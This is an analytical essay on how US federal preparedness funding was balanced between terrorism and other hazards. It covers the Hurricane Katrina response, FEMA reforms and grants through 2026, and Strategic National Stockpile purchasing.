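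The administration's budget request for 2006 comes closer to showing terrorism programmes displacing all-hazards ones. It would have kept the total almost level, adding only $15 million, while giving terrorism programmes $255 million more and all-hazards programmes $240 million less. Most of the cut, $215 million, would have come from funding for firefighters. The administration also wanted about $600 million for a new programme to protect ports, transit systems and other infrastructure, partly to replace existing transport security grants. Because the request was a proposal to Congress, it is evidence of what the administration wanted but doesn't establish whether responders lost funding.

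Terrorism funding also grew less steadily than a comparison of 2001 and 2005 suggests. Appropriations for State Homeland Security Grants rose from about $109 million to almost $1.1 billion over those years, and those for urban area grants rose from $21 million to $885 million. But GAO told Congress that state grant awards, which differ slightly from appropriations, had peaked at about $2.1 billion in 2003 and then fallen by almost half. Awards to urban areas rose from $596 million to $855 million between 2003 and 2005, so more of the terrorism money was going to cities that DHS considered likely targets.

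### A guaranteed share for every state

Much of the terrorism money went to places that terrorists were unlikely to attack. The USA PATRIOT Act guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of the funds for the state grant programme. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico received the same share, and four smaller territories received 0.25 per cent each. Together, the guarantees took up

52 × 0.75% + 4 × 0.25% = 40%

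of the money. Congress had not said how to divide the remaining 60 per cent, and in fiscal 2004 DHS chose to do it by population. Congress then told it to use the same method in 2005. Neither part of the formula took account of the threat of attack, except insofar as places with more people offer more targets.

The Congressional Research Service compared Wyoming and New York. In fiscal 2005, Wyoming received $9 million for about 499,000 people, or $18.00 each, and New York received $49.4 million for about 19.2 million people, or $2.57 each. The guarantee accounts for almost all of the difference per person. It was worth roughly $8 million to each state that year, or about $16 per resident in Wyoming and 42 cents in New York.

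The comparison leaves out the urban area grants, which DHS distributed among 50 selected areas according to threat, population density, critical infrastructure and similar factors. Some minimum for each state is also defensible, because a trained chemical team costs about as much in a small state as in a large one. Even so, it's hard to believe that an extra dollar reduced the expected harm from terrorism as much in Wyoming as in New York.

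In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the government, recommended distributing the money by risk and vulnerability. A House committee proposed cutting the equal shares from 40 per cent of the total to about 14 per cent, and the administration also wanted a formula based on risk. Congress kept the old formula for 2005.

The administration based its proposal on terrorism risk, directing money towards likely targets without considering whether some of it should go to floods or earthquakes instead. The change could have hurt preparation for natural disasters because, according to the Congressional Research Service, many states also relied on these grants for that purpose. A rural state that got more terrorism money than its risk justified could spend part of it on equipment that was useful in a flood, and a better-targeted formula would have reduced that money.

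DHS officials defended the proposed change by saying that cuts would not hinder states' efforts against terrorism, because the states had received so much federal aid since 2001. The officials had an interest in making the cuts sound painless. But if they were right, an extra dollar of terrorism funding was no longer achieving much in some states, and spending it on another hazard might have reduced expected harm.

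### Objections from responders and state managers

Local departments had not reorganised around terrorism, and 61 of the 69 that GAO interviewed between May 2004 and May 2005 said their emergency plans covered the full range of hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were far more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and gave those hazards priority. Many departments also worried about the cost of maintaining what the grants had bought. Responders in 59 departments named funding over several years among their top problems, and those in one locality said they could not maintain their equipment without further help from DHS.

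A fire chief who knows the local flood record can be right about what the town will probably face, but has no access to intelligence about planned attacks and little reason to consider losses that would fall mainly on another city. Departments also benefit from any rule that lets them spend federal money more freely. Their answers are good evidence that federal and local priorities differed, but weaker evidence that the federal priorities were wrong.

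DHS also could not show that its priorities were right. GAO concluded that the federal government had spent billions of dollars on preparedness without "a clear, risk-based strategic plan". DHS was designing a method to compare possible investments, including their costs and the risks they addressed, but did not expect it to be fully in place before October 2008. Until then, DHS and its critics had no common estimate of how much harm each use of an additional dollar would prevent.

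In July 2005 Michael Chertoff, who had succeeded Ridge as Secretary, announced a plan to remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work and leave it with response and recovery. State emergency managers warned DHS that it was concentrating on terrorism at the expense of natural disasters. GAO released its findings on 11 August, and Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast 18 days later. In September, Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the department's response "might have been predicted" from what responders had told GAO. Whether the focus on terrorism caused the failures is disputed.

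## Whether the focus on terrorism explains the failures after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, and within hours New Orleans was flooding through breached levees. The storm killed 1,326 people in three states and displaced more than 700,000, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006). Critics soon blamed the failures in the response on the government's focus on terrorism, which was plausible because DHS had absorbed FEMA and gave most of its responder grants to terrorism programmes. But FEMA also had inexperienced leaders and a new response plan, and the flood would have tested any agency.

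### What went wrong

Local officials ordered the evacuation of New Orleans late and without accounting for the poorest residents. Most of the roughly 900 people who died in the city were elderly, and many lived in nursing homes. At one home the staff fled and 34 patients died in the floodwater, according to the Hoover Institution.

FEMA sent supplies but could not track most state requests through to delivery. Its staff used paper forms and improvised spreadsheets. The sociologist Charles Perrow reports in *Using Organizations* (2005) that 4,000 trucks hauled 91,000 tons of ice across the country at a cost of more than $100 million, and that most of it never arrived.

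The storm also knocked out telephone lines, mobile phone towers and many satellite antennae. Local officials begged for help, but FEMA would not provide it without request forms, which the officials had no working fax machines to send. Three days after the storm, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said on television that the federal government had learned only that day about the thousands of people stranded at the New Orleans convention centre.

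Search and rescue went better, and crews and volunteers saved an estimated 50,000 people. But none of FEMA's 28 search and rescue teams was capable of water rescue, which made up most of the work. Coordination was also poor, so some teams searched buildings that others had already checked.

### The case against the focus on terrorism

Perrow argued that political leaders had used FEMA for purposes other than disaster relief. Under President Reagan, it had neglected disaster relief to prepare for nuclear war and domestic unrest. Under George W. Bush, he thought, it served counterterrorism, political patronage and privatization. As experienced managers left, the staff below them lost confidence and protected their careers by following rules, even when the rules made no sense. For example, he reports that air evacuation slowed to a crawl while FEMA looked for security screeners and more than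 50 air marshals, as procedures adopted after September 2001 required.

The screening delay is the most direct link he offers between counterterrorism and a failure in New Orleans. His account of morale is more speculative, since he knew of no research confirming it. In October 2005 he wrote that the cause of the failures was still unclear.

Kathleen Tierney, who directed the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado, put more weight on FEMA's loss of staff and standing. In SSRC's *The Red Pill* (2005), she describes FEMA as a minor part of DHS, a department of 180,000 people dominated by military, security and police agencies. Career staff complained that "we can't get heard in DHS because we don't carry guns". Many experienced people left after the September 11 attacks, and more left after DHS opened. She also says the department almost abandoned mitigation and shut emergency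 managers out of its planning. Hurricanes and earthquakes got onto the list of 15 planning scenarios only after a few senior officials kept pressing for them.

Thomas Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) focuses on mitigation and command-and-control planning. Congress cut mitigation funding, made states and localities compete for it and required a larger local contribution. DHS wrote plans in Washington and used grants to make local officials follow them, although much of any disaster response is improvised locally. Birkland thinks the September 11 attacks gave little reason to redesign emergency management, since responders in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well.

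A critic who blames the focus on terrorism for what happened in New Orleans has to show that FEMA got worse, that counterterrorism made it worse, and that a better FEMA would have avoided the failures. Most of the evidence from Perrow, Tierney and Birkland concerns FEMA's decline. Birkland says his argument about the decline does not depend on Katrina, so he could be right about the agency even if New Orleans would have suffered almost as much under the FEMA of the 1990s.

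### Other explanations

Birkland concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even that earlier FEMA, and notes that the Bush administration argued the same in its own review. The hardest-hit towns lost power, water, roads and telephones together, and many local responders were themselves victims. Perrow found this explanation persuasive but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why officials turned away volunteer doctors who lacked a local licence, or confiscated evacuees' canned rations in case the cans held explosives. He is right about those decisions, but an agency can be both overwhelmed and rigid, and the rigid decisions account for only some of the delay.

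State and city officials made serious mistakes too. Birkland faults Mayor Ray Nagin and his staff for not carrying out New Orleans's existing emergency plan. The Louisiana governor's office stopped holding joint briefings with federal officials after an argument on 31 August. Mississippi and Alabama worked under the same federal plans and grant rules, yet the DHS Office of Inspector General found better coordination there. Neither state had a flooded city the size of New Orleans, so the comparison is rough. Still, a national focus on terrorism can't easily explain why Louisiana did worse than its neighbours.

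The levees failed partly because of poor planning and botched contract work, according to the Hoover Institution. Money was also short. The Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue* (2005) reports that the Army Corps of Engineers asked for $78 million in 2005 for a flood control project in and around New Orleans. President Bush cut the request to $30 million, and Congress approved $36.5 million. The newspaper connects the shortfall to the White House's priority on defence and national security, but the shortfalls had begun under President Clinton. More money might not have corrected the bad construction, either.

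FEMA's leaders had little experience with disasters. Joseph Allbaugh, Brown's college roommate and the manager of Bush's 2000 campaign, had brought him into the agency from the International Arabian Horse Association. Patronage at FEMA predated the September 11 attacks. Allbaugh was already running the agency by then, and in 1993 an expert panel had found far too many political appointees among its leaders. Tierney calls Witt's years as director an anomaly and says that under Allbaugh the agency returned to "business as usual".

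The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted to keep FEMA inside DHS, argued that FEMA had never had the resources for a catastrophe. The agency had about 2,500 permanent employees and a core budget of just under $1 billion, and its main job was to coordinate help from others. The Inspector General's findings support this. The office found that before 2001 FEMA had done no planning specifically for catastrophic natural disasters, apart from hurricane evacuation plans. FEMA stopped running large natural disaster exercises in 1998 because its leaders preferred smaller discussions around a table. Over ten years, its exercise budget fell by more than 90 per cent to less than $200,000, while one large exercise costs at least $500,000. The focus on counterterrorism after 2001 can't explain decisions made earlier, under Witt.

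### What the official inquiries found

A February 2006 memo from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure grouped the expected findings of several reviews, including those by the White House and a House select committee, under three headings: how ready the government was, what senior officials decided, and how they carried out the plans. In April, WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006) reported that the DHS Inspector General had reinforced many of the House and White House findings. It listed poor communications, weak coordination and late supplies. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee still preparing its own report, called FEMA's failures "unacceptable". These accounts mostly describe how the response failed and leave open how much the focus on terrorism contributed.

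The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that preparing for terrorism had overshadowed preparing for natural hazards "both in perception and in application". The Gulf Coast had 91 federal disaster and emergency declarations in the ten years to September 2005, all for natural hazards, yet the government reserved much of the region's preparedness money for terrorism. FEMA had no large natural disaster exercises of its own, so it joined military ones, whose scenarios usually included an attack as well. One 2004 exercise simulated a bomb spreading radioactive material as a hurricane struck Texas.

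The office is less clear on whether preparedness for natural hazards lost money. It says that federal funding for all-hazards preparedness grants had decreased, then says two pages later that it had not. Its figures for Louisiana show that combined federal and state funding under the main all-hazards grant rose from $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005. Some of that increase may reflect a change in accounting, since the government had allocated the grant's terrorism money separately until 2002. State officials said the grant covered only about half of what they needed, but that doesn't mean it had been cut, and these figures don't show that counterterrorism took money from Louisiana's emergency managers.

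The Hoover Institution similarly says that the focus on terrorism complicated preparation for natural disasters but did not take resources from it, because states and localities were busy writing plans for attacks and often neglected their plans for natural disasters.

One of the Inspector General's findings supports Birkland's criticism of central planning more directly. DHS had adopted the National Response Plan in December 2004 and was still putting it into practice when Katrina struck. According to the office, adjusting to the new plan "significantly impeded" FEMA's initial response. Changes made after the September 11 attacks therefore made the response worse for hurricane victims. The new system was not necessarily a bad one, because any new plan causes confusion at first, and the office thought the plan's command structure had some success in Mississippi and Alabama.

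### Capabilities that terrorism grants also paid for

If the government had simply moved money from hurricanes to terrorism, the worst failures should have been in capabilities needed only for floods. Radios, warehouses and evacuation plans should have improved, because terrorism funding had grown so much and responders need them after an attack too.

| What failed | Would a large attack need it? | Connection to the focus on terrorism |
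|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Yes, as in DHS's nuclear scenario | Weak, since planners for either hazard needed it |
| Supply tracking | Yes | Weak: FEMA ran the system, while the terrorism grants went to states and localities |
| Communications | Yes | Weak: the area had a grant for a new network but never installed it |
| Water rescue | Seldom | Possible, but FEMA's teams also suited earthquakes |

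Communications are the clearest case. In 2003 New Orleans and seven surrounding parishes (Louisiana's counties) won a $7 million federal grant to link their responders' radios and telephones on one network. According to the Hoover Institution, the mayor's office could not choose between competing proposals from technology companies, and nobody installed the system. The Heritage Foundation adds that the storm's floodwater submerged New Orleans fire stations and much of the equipment bought with federal money. More money for natural disasters would not have solved either problem unless someone had also managed the purchase and stored the equipment on high ground.

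FEMA had known about its supply problem since the Florida hurricanes of 2004. It started work on a better tracking system in the summer of 2005, too late for Katrina, and twice postponed completion, eventually to October 2009. A department preparing for a nuclear attack would have needed that system just as much, so the delay looks more like poor management than a preference for one hazard.

Water rescue fits the critics' argument better, because few terrorist attacks require it. But FEMA had trained its teams to search collapsed buildings, a skill as useful after an earthquake as after a bombing. Eight water rescue teams from California began work on 31 August, after FEMA had resolved questions about their legal liability and waited for approval of military flights.

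Budget labels can be misleading here as well. To show how little DHS spent on emergency preparedness, Tierney notes that almost half its budget went to border and transport security and another 20 per cent to the Coast Guard. But the Coast Guard had rescued 32,967 people by 6 September, about two-thirds of the estimated total. FEMA's teams had rescued 6,582 by the end of September.

### Andrew in 1992 and Florida in 2004

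FEMA's response to Hurricane Andrew, nine years before the September 11 attacks, was also slow and confused, so the agency could fail without a focus on terrorism. But Andrew fits Perrow's broader argument that security work weakens disaster relief, because much of FEMA was then preparing for nuclear war. On his reading, the agency failed twice when security came first and did well in the years between. However, no storm on Katrina's scale struck during those years. A good record in ordinary disasters is weak evidence of how Witt's FEMA would have handled a catastrophe, especially since it had not planned for one.

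The Florida hurricanes of 2004 pose a problem for critics who blame the focus on terrorism. Four storms hit the state after FEMA had joined DHS and terrorism grants had risen sharply, yet the Heritage Foundation says the speed of FEMA's response drew no significant criticism. Perrow suggests that reporters may have missed the agency's decline because the storms were less serious. He also suggests that the administration took more care over Florida because it needed the state's votes, and notes that FEMA approved more than $31 million for residents the storms had not affected.

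Florida's own emergency services probably explain its success in 2004 better than FEMA's performance does, so that success doesn't show that FEMA was working well. Hurricane Wilma, which struck Florida in October 2005, was far stronger than Hurricane Isabel, which hit North Carolina in 2003, but the DHS Office of Inspector General found that Florida needed much less federal help. North Carolina needed federal supplies at once, while Florida provided many of its own.

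The demands on FEMA were also far smaller in 2004 than after Katrina. FEMA made emergency payments to about 95,000 applicants after the four Florida storms and to about 803,000 after Katrina. Some of that gap exists because FEMA loosened its rules in 2005. Even so, an agency able to cope with the Florida storms could still have been unready for Katrina.

The response to Hurricane Rita, which struck the Gulf Coast in September 2005, doesn't show whether the focus on terrorism explains the failures either. Some reporters thought FEMA did much better than after Katrina, and others thought it did almost as badly. Rita was also easier to respond to, because it missed the major cities and troops were already in the region.

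### Which parts of the critique hold up

The critics have good evidence that terrorism took up emergency managers' time. Eric Holdeman, who ran the emergency office in King County, Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that his staff had spent 75 per cent of their time preparing for natural hazards before the attacks. By 2005 they spent 25 per cent, and administering DHS grants took up the rest. Holdeman was a public critic of DHS and his county is a long way from New Orleans, but an emergency official in a large southern city told Tierney much the same. Extra grant money can therefore reduce preparation for floods even if the flood budget stays the same.

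There is also good evidence that reorganisation weakened FEMA's ties with the states. Its regional staff had used all-hazards grants to influence state training, planning and exercises. After DHS moved those grants to the office responsible for terrorism programmes, FEMA staff attended state exercises as guests, and only when they had money for travel. The ties had already been loosening before that. In 2000, when FEMA merged its grants to give states more freedom, it dropped a rule requiring them to test their response to a natural disaster every four years. Closer ties might have prevented some of the confusion in Louisiana, but nobody has measured how much.

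The evidence on lost staff is weaker than Tierney's account suggests. FEMA's Response Division had more than 100 vacancies in June 2005. The Inspector General's office says that vacancies had grown since the move into DHS, but it could not say by how much because FEMA had kept baseline figures only since January 2005. FEMA set aside 3 per cent of its budget for DHS programmes, a small but direct cost of belonging to the department. It also left 15 per cent of its positions empty to save money, and frequent reorganisations, which had begun in the 1990s, delayed hiring.

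Cuts to mitigation are the weakest part of the argument that the focus on terrorism explains the failures after Katrina. The administration had decided to end Project Impact, a FEMA mitigation programme, before the September 11 attacks. Birkland acknowledges that there was little evaluation of whether the programme worked, although its defenders could point to the Seattle area, where FEMA money had strengthened homes and schools before an earthquake in 2001. Mitigation also takes years to reduce losses, so cuts made after 2001 had little time to affect New Orleans. Only the timing supports the claim that counterterrorism left the levees short of money.

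The best evidence of misallocation involves a much smaller sum. In 2001 FEMA named a major hurricane in New Orleans as one of the three most likely catastrophes in the country. In 2003 it asked DHS for an extra $4.5 million to plan for catastrophes in five high-risk communities, but did not get it. FEMA cut other programmes to pay for Hurricane Pam, a planning exercise in July 2004 in which more than 350 people worked through a simulated storm that flooded New Orleans. It scheduled a second round for April 2005 on subjects including transport, communications and security, but its leaders never approved the money.

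The $4.5 million was less than 0.2 per cent of what Congress gave to terrorism programmes for first responders in fiscal 2005. Nobody has shown that DHS refused the request in order to pay for counterterrorism, and a finished plan might have gone unused, as the city's existing one did. But it's hard to believe that the last $4.5 million of terrorism grants prevented as much expected harm as a plan for flooding in New Orleans would have.

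## Rules for balancing hazards since 2006, and how they have held

In October 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which left FEMA inside DHS but made it much harder for the department to take away the agency's responsibilities. FEMA later required states and cities to assess all their hazards as a condition of federal grants. These rules have done more to preserve FEMA than to determine which hazards get money.

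### What the 2006 law protected

The Heritage Foundation notes that the 2002 law creating DHS limited FEMA's lead on preparedness to "nonterrorist-related disasters". The 2006 Act returned most preparedness work to FEMA, including the grants that DHS had moved out of the agency. According to GAO, FEMA was to lead a "risk-based, comprehensive emergency management system" that ran from preparedness to recovery and mitigation.

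The Act also bars the Secretary of Homeland Security from substantially reducing FEMA's functions, or its ability to perform them, without new legislation. Under that rule, Chertoff could not have removed FEMA's preparedness work on his own authority, as he planned to in July 2005.

Congress did not decide how much of FEMA's money each hazard should get, though, and it kept the terrorism grants separate. A 2007 law requires at least a quarter of the main state and urban grants to go to police work to prevent terrorism. There is a fair case for reserving this money, because a state that pays for an investigation may be protecting a city elsewhere and would probably spend too little on prevention if it could spend the money freely. The case for reserving money is weaker for equipment that mainly protects the town that owns it.

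The Obama administration proposed merging the preparedness grants in its budget requests for fiscal 2013 and 2014. Congress refused both times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026). Lawmakers objected that they had never authorised the merged programme, that the proposal lacked detail, and that the people affected had been given too little say in it. So FEMA never got a pooled budget to go with its restored all-hazards mandate.

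### Hazard assessments and where the money went

GAO reported that FEMA required state and local governments receiving homeland security grants to complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment and set their own capability requirements by the end of 2012. Officials choose the hazards that concern them, estimate what each would demand and rate how well they could cope. A state might aim to shelter 10,000 people, find that it can shelter 6,000 and report a gap of 4,000. FEMA introduced numerical gaps like this in 2018.

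The assessments corrected one fault of the Homeland Security Council's 15 national scenarios, which left out floods. A county on a flood plain can now base its plans on flooding.

GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) compared states' and localities' ratings of their own preparedness with their grant spending. From fiscal 2013 to 2018, they put $7.3 billion of $8.3 billion in preparedness grants, or 88 per cent, into response, terrorism prevention and capabilities that serve every mission area, such as planning. They already rated themselves better prepared in these areas than in others. They consistently gave their lowest ratings to capabilities such as disaster housing and cybersecurity. FEMA encouraged them to spend on the known gaps but did not require it.

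The spending may have produced some of the high ratings. A low rating doesn't prove that the next dollar would do more good there, since disaster housing is expensive and a state may reasonably expect federal help with it. Because GAO sorted the money by type of work, it's impossible to tell from its figures whether spending on terrorism displaced spending on floods. But most of the money clearly did not go to the gaps that the assessments identified.

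FEMA was slow to use the results itself. In 2011 GAO recommended a national assessment of capability gaps to help FEMA decide which grants mattered most, but FEMA still had not completed one in March 2020. It developed its first review of federal capabilities in 2022. In May 2024, according to GAO, the White House budget office approved a FEMA document setting out the resources needed to close six of 24 national gaps. FEMA expected to cover the rest in 2025 and 2026.

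### Most of the money is still for terrorism

The two largest terrorism grants, for states and for urban areas, together fell from about $2.7 billion in 2003 to $784 million in 2012, according to GAO. Most of that drop came before the first assessments were due, so the assessments can't explain it. The grants rose to $982 million in 2017 and were $927 million in 2025.

The programmes the Congressional Research Service lists for fiscal 2025 add up to about $1.9 billion, though it gives a total of $1.7 billion. They divide by main purpose roughly as follows.

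| Main purpose | Fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and physical security | $1,400m | 73% |
| All hazards | $330m | 17% |
| Cybersecurity | $104m | 5% |
| Border security | $81m | 4% |

The table leaves out firefighter grants, which made up most of GAO's all-hazards total in 2005. Without them, all-hazards programmes received about 9 per cent of the money that year, so their share has roughly doubled since, though the two counts don't cover identical programmes. Emergency Management Performance Grants, the main all-hazards grants, rose from $180 million in 2005 to $320 million in 2025, but inflation accounts for most of the increase.

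The table also omits grants for emergency operations centres, for which the only available figure is $103 million in 2024. Including it would raise the all-hazards share to 21 per cent. The split looks similar in 2026. FEMA offered more than $1.5 billion through seven programmes for terrorism and other threats, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also offered $420 million for emergency management and operations centres, according to FireRescue1's *FEMA announces $420M in grants for emergency management* (2026).

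### Border enforcement and elections

Homeland Security Secretaries can also reserve grant money for their own priorities. In 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary, named five: crowded places and other "soft targets", homeland security task forces and intelligence-sharing centres, cybersecurity, election security, and border crisis response and enforcement. FEMA (2025) announced that recipients of the main terrorism grants had to spend at least 30 per cent of their awards on these priorities, including at least 10 per cent of the total on the border and 3 per cent on election security, which covered checking that poll workers were US citizens.

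FEMA said the changes followed a review to remove waste and fraud, and that DHS was returning to its core mission of protecting Americans and the rule of law. It also said recipients could no longer use the money for climate change "pet projects" or to house illegal immigrants in luxury hotels.

Earlier administrations had also changed the priorities, and their lists included domestic violent extremism and threats to elections. Election systems can be attacked, and a sudden rise in border crossings can strain local services, so both subjects could reasonably be priorities. But FEMA's announcement gave no estimate of the harm the new minimums would prevent, and a state whose own assessment ranked wildfire first still had to meet them.

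Twelve states and the District of Columbia sued over other changes to the 2025 grants, which cut their awards and shortened the time they had to spend the money from three years to one. A court ordered FEMA to reissue the plaintiffs' award letters, according to Cal OES's *DHS FEMA Grant Guidance FAQs* (2026). The shorter deadline revived responders' old complaint about the lack of multi-year funding. Border security and elections were priorities again in 2026, and states and local governments sued over immigration and diversity conditions on several FEMA grants.

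### What "risk-informed" could mean

In Executive Order 14239 of March 2025, President Trump proposed replacing the all-hazards approach to critical infrastructure with a "risk-informed" one, but named no replacement for preparedness and response. The policies up for review include HSPD-5, which President Bush issued in 2003, and the national preparedness directive that President Obama issued in 2011.

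The order required a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a National Risk Register within 240 days. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June 2026, a year late. It still describes the register, which was due in November 2025, as future work.

In the strategy, the White House argues that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". Its main evidence is the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers. That is weak evidence against a planning method, because costs would also rise if storms became more frequent or people built more houses on the coast. The White House also equates all-hazards with "one-size-fits-all", which contradicts FEMA's 1996 guide.

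If "risk-informed" means ranking hazards by the harm that spending could avoid, it would address a complaint GAO made in 2005. If it means giving up shared plans for evacuation and shelter, governments would lose the savings that made all-hazards planning attractive. The strategy gives the most support to a narrower federal role, in which Washington would concentrate on events that no state can manage alone and states would pay for routine disasters themselves.

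That sounds favourable to preparing for catastrophes, but the White House also wants to assess risk without "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, the same as for a $10 billion flood with a 1 in 10 chance each year. An official who rejects the first event as speculative without doing this calculation treats its expected cost as zero. Until the White House publishes the register, the public cannot tell which threats it considers too speculative to count.

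### The cancellation and return of BRIC

Congress set a separate rule for mitigation in the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018, which Trump signed in his first term. Each time the president declares a major disaster, he may set aside money to reduce future damage, up to 6 per cent of the estimated aid under seven sections of the main disaster relief law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2020 FEMA created the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) to award the money. The COVID-19 declarations increased the fund, and Congress later added $1 billion over five years.

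FEMA cancelled BRIC in April 2025, calling it "wasteful and ineffective". The decision halted about $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects, including flood works in Louisiana and Florida, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order on lawsuit*. FEMA later said the programme had become too bureaucratic and too focused on climate change under President Biden. Noem gave a broader reason in August 2025. According to The Independent's *Trump proposed getting rid of FEMA*, she said Trump wanted the federal government to respond to disasters and do less long-term mitigation.

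The complaint about bureaucracy has some support. By January 2026 FEMA had committed only $359 million of the $2.3 billion it offered for fiscal 2022, and $39 million of the $1 billion for 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025*. The cancellation must explain part of the shortfall. Others had complained that BRIC favoured coastal states and that rural areas struggled to apply.

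Critics pointed to the losses that mitigation prevents. CBS cites a 2024 study, funded by the US Chamber of Commerce, which found that each dollar spent on disaster preparation saved $13. That figure includes wider economic effects, so it isn't comparable with FEMA's earlier estimate of $2 in recovery costs. Some BRIC projects may have been poor value, but that is a reason to select projects better, just as slow administration is a reason to speed up the programme. Cancelling BRIC stopped the good projects too.

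Twenty-two Democratic-led states and the District of Columbia sued. In December 2025 Judge Richard Stearns ruled that FEMA could not eliminate BRIC, and in March 2026, with the money still frozen, he ordered the agency to take steps to restore the program. Less than three weeks later, FEMA opened applications for $1 billion covering fiscal 2024 and 2025. The agency now gives priority to poor communities, new applicants and construction projects that are ready to start. It no longer pays for mitigation planning or provides direct technical help, which could make it harder for small towns to get a project ready.

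FEMA was cutting back on mitigation in general, and there is no sign that the cancelled money went to another hazard. Rules that balance hazards against one another offer little protection when an administration wants to spend less on all of them. Here the states had a statute to sue under, but they still lost about a year.

### Proposals to shrink or move FEMA

In January 2025 Trump appointed a FEMA Review Council and, around the same time, dismissed every member of the National Advisory Council, which Congress had created in 2006 to advise FEMA's head. The new council approved its final report on 7 May 2026. It argued that FEMA had taken on too many missions, most recently vaccination during the pandemic, and that these had pulled it away from its core role, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*. The council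 still kept the mission of protecting the country "from all hazards", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* points out.

The council recommends raising the damage threshold for federal disaster aid by more than half. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports that, by the council's own figures, 29 per cent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have missed the new threshold. GAO and FEMA had both found the existing threshold too low, and supporters expect states to prepare better if they bear more of the cost. But many state emergency officials say they lack the money and staff, and GAO found in December 2025 that capabilities varied widely among states and localities. A higher threshold would shift federal money towards the largest disasters, so places with frequent,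 moderate floods would lose most unless states made up the difference.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the report does not discuss the future of funding for mitigation before disasters. The report also dropped a draft proposal to cut FEMA's staff by half. In *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, Hersher (2026) reports that David Richardson, who led the agency in 2025 and tried to eliminate it, now says the administration has given up that goal. The 2006 Act probably helped FEMA survive, because DHS could not legally dismantle it alone, but the administration also faced a run of major disasters and opposition from Congress and the public.

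Some members of Congress want to take FEMA out of DHS. A House committee approved a bill to do so in September 2025, though by May 2026 the Senate had no matching bill. The House bill would give DHS a year to decide how to manage the preparedness grants that FEMA now runs. If DHS kept them, FEMA would lose control of preparedness money, as it did in 2004.

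## The Strategic National Stockpile: anthrax and smallpox against pandemic supplies

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment for emergencies that exhaust local supplies. Congress lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services decide which threats it covers. FEMA never had that freedom with its preparedness grants, most of which Congress reserved for terrorism. The stockpile is therefore a good test of whether a broad mandate is enough to keep most of the money from going to one or two threats.

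From fiscal 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief, about three-quarters of federal spending on products for the Strategic National Stockpile went to anthrax and smallpox. The stockpile did not have enough supplies for a pandemic. In December 2019 it held 12.6 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that hospital staff wear around infectious patients, or about one for every 26 Americans.

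### A mission that covers any health emergency

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up the stockpile in 1999 with $51 million from Congress. GAO's 2022 audit, *Public Health Preparedness*, describes the stockpile's first purpose as responding to chemical or biological attacks. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023) quotes slightly wider wording from the law: "potential biological, disease and chemical threats to civilian populations".

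In 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress gave the stockpile its present name and added medical devices and other supplies. It also defined the mission as protecting the country's health "in the event of a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency". The Secretary decides what types and amounts of supplies are "appropriate and practicable", taking other sources into account. The current law explicitly mentions personal protective equipment, such as masks, gloves and gowns.

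The Department of Homeland Security held the stockpile only from 2002 to 2004. HHS then took it back, and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran it until 2018. Since then, another part of HHS, now called the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), has run it. So health officials, not homeland security officials, made the purchases of 2015 to 2021.

The government has used the stockpile in many kinds of emergency. It first sent out supplies after the attacks of 2001. The later deployments GAO lists include responses to Hurricane Katrina, the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, none of which was an attack.

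### How a product reaches the warehouse

A new drug or vaccine usually passes through five steps on its way into the stockpile:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and decides which ones could affect national security. Officials call this decision a material threat determination.
2. HHS estimates what each agent could do to public health and which medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines, tests or devices) would protect people from it.
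3. An interagency group, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), recommends what to develop and stockpile. HHS formed it in 2006, and its members come from health, defence, intelligence and agriculture agencies.
4. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office within ASPR, pays companies to finish developing a product. It can also buy the product before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, using a fund called Project BioShield.
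5. Once the FDA approves the product, the stockpile normally takes over the cost of replacing it as it expires.

The law doesn't require the fifth step. BARDA officials told GAO that the stockpile isn't required to buy what BARDA has developed, but generally has.

BARDA can spend BioShield money only on threats with a material threat determination, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The biological threats on that list include anthrax, smallpox, botulism, plague and Ebola, but not influenza or coronaviruses. A company developing a new anthrax drug therefore has a customer before approval and a likely customer afterwards. A company developing a drug for an unlisted emerging virus has a harder time. ASPR says BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy products for emerging infectious diseases, so it supports them only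 when they also work against a listed threat, pandemic influenza or many threats at once.

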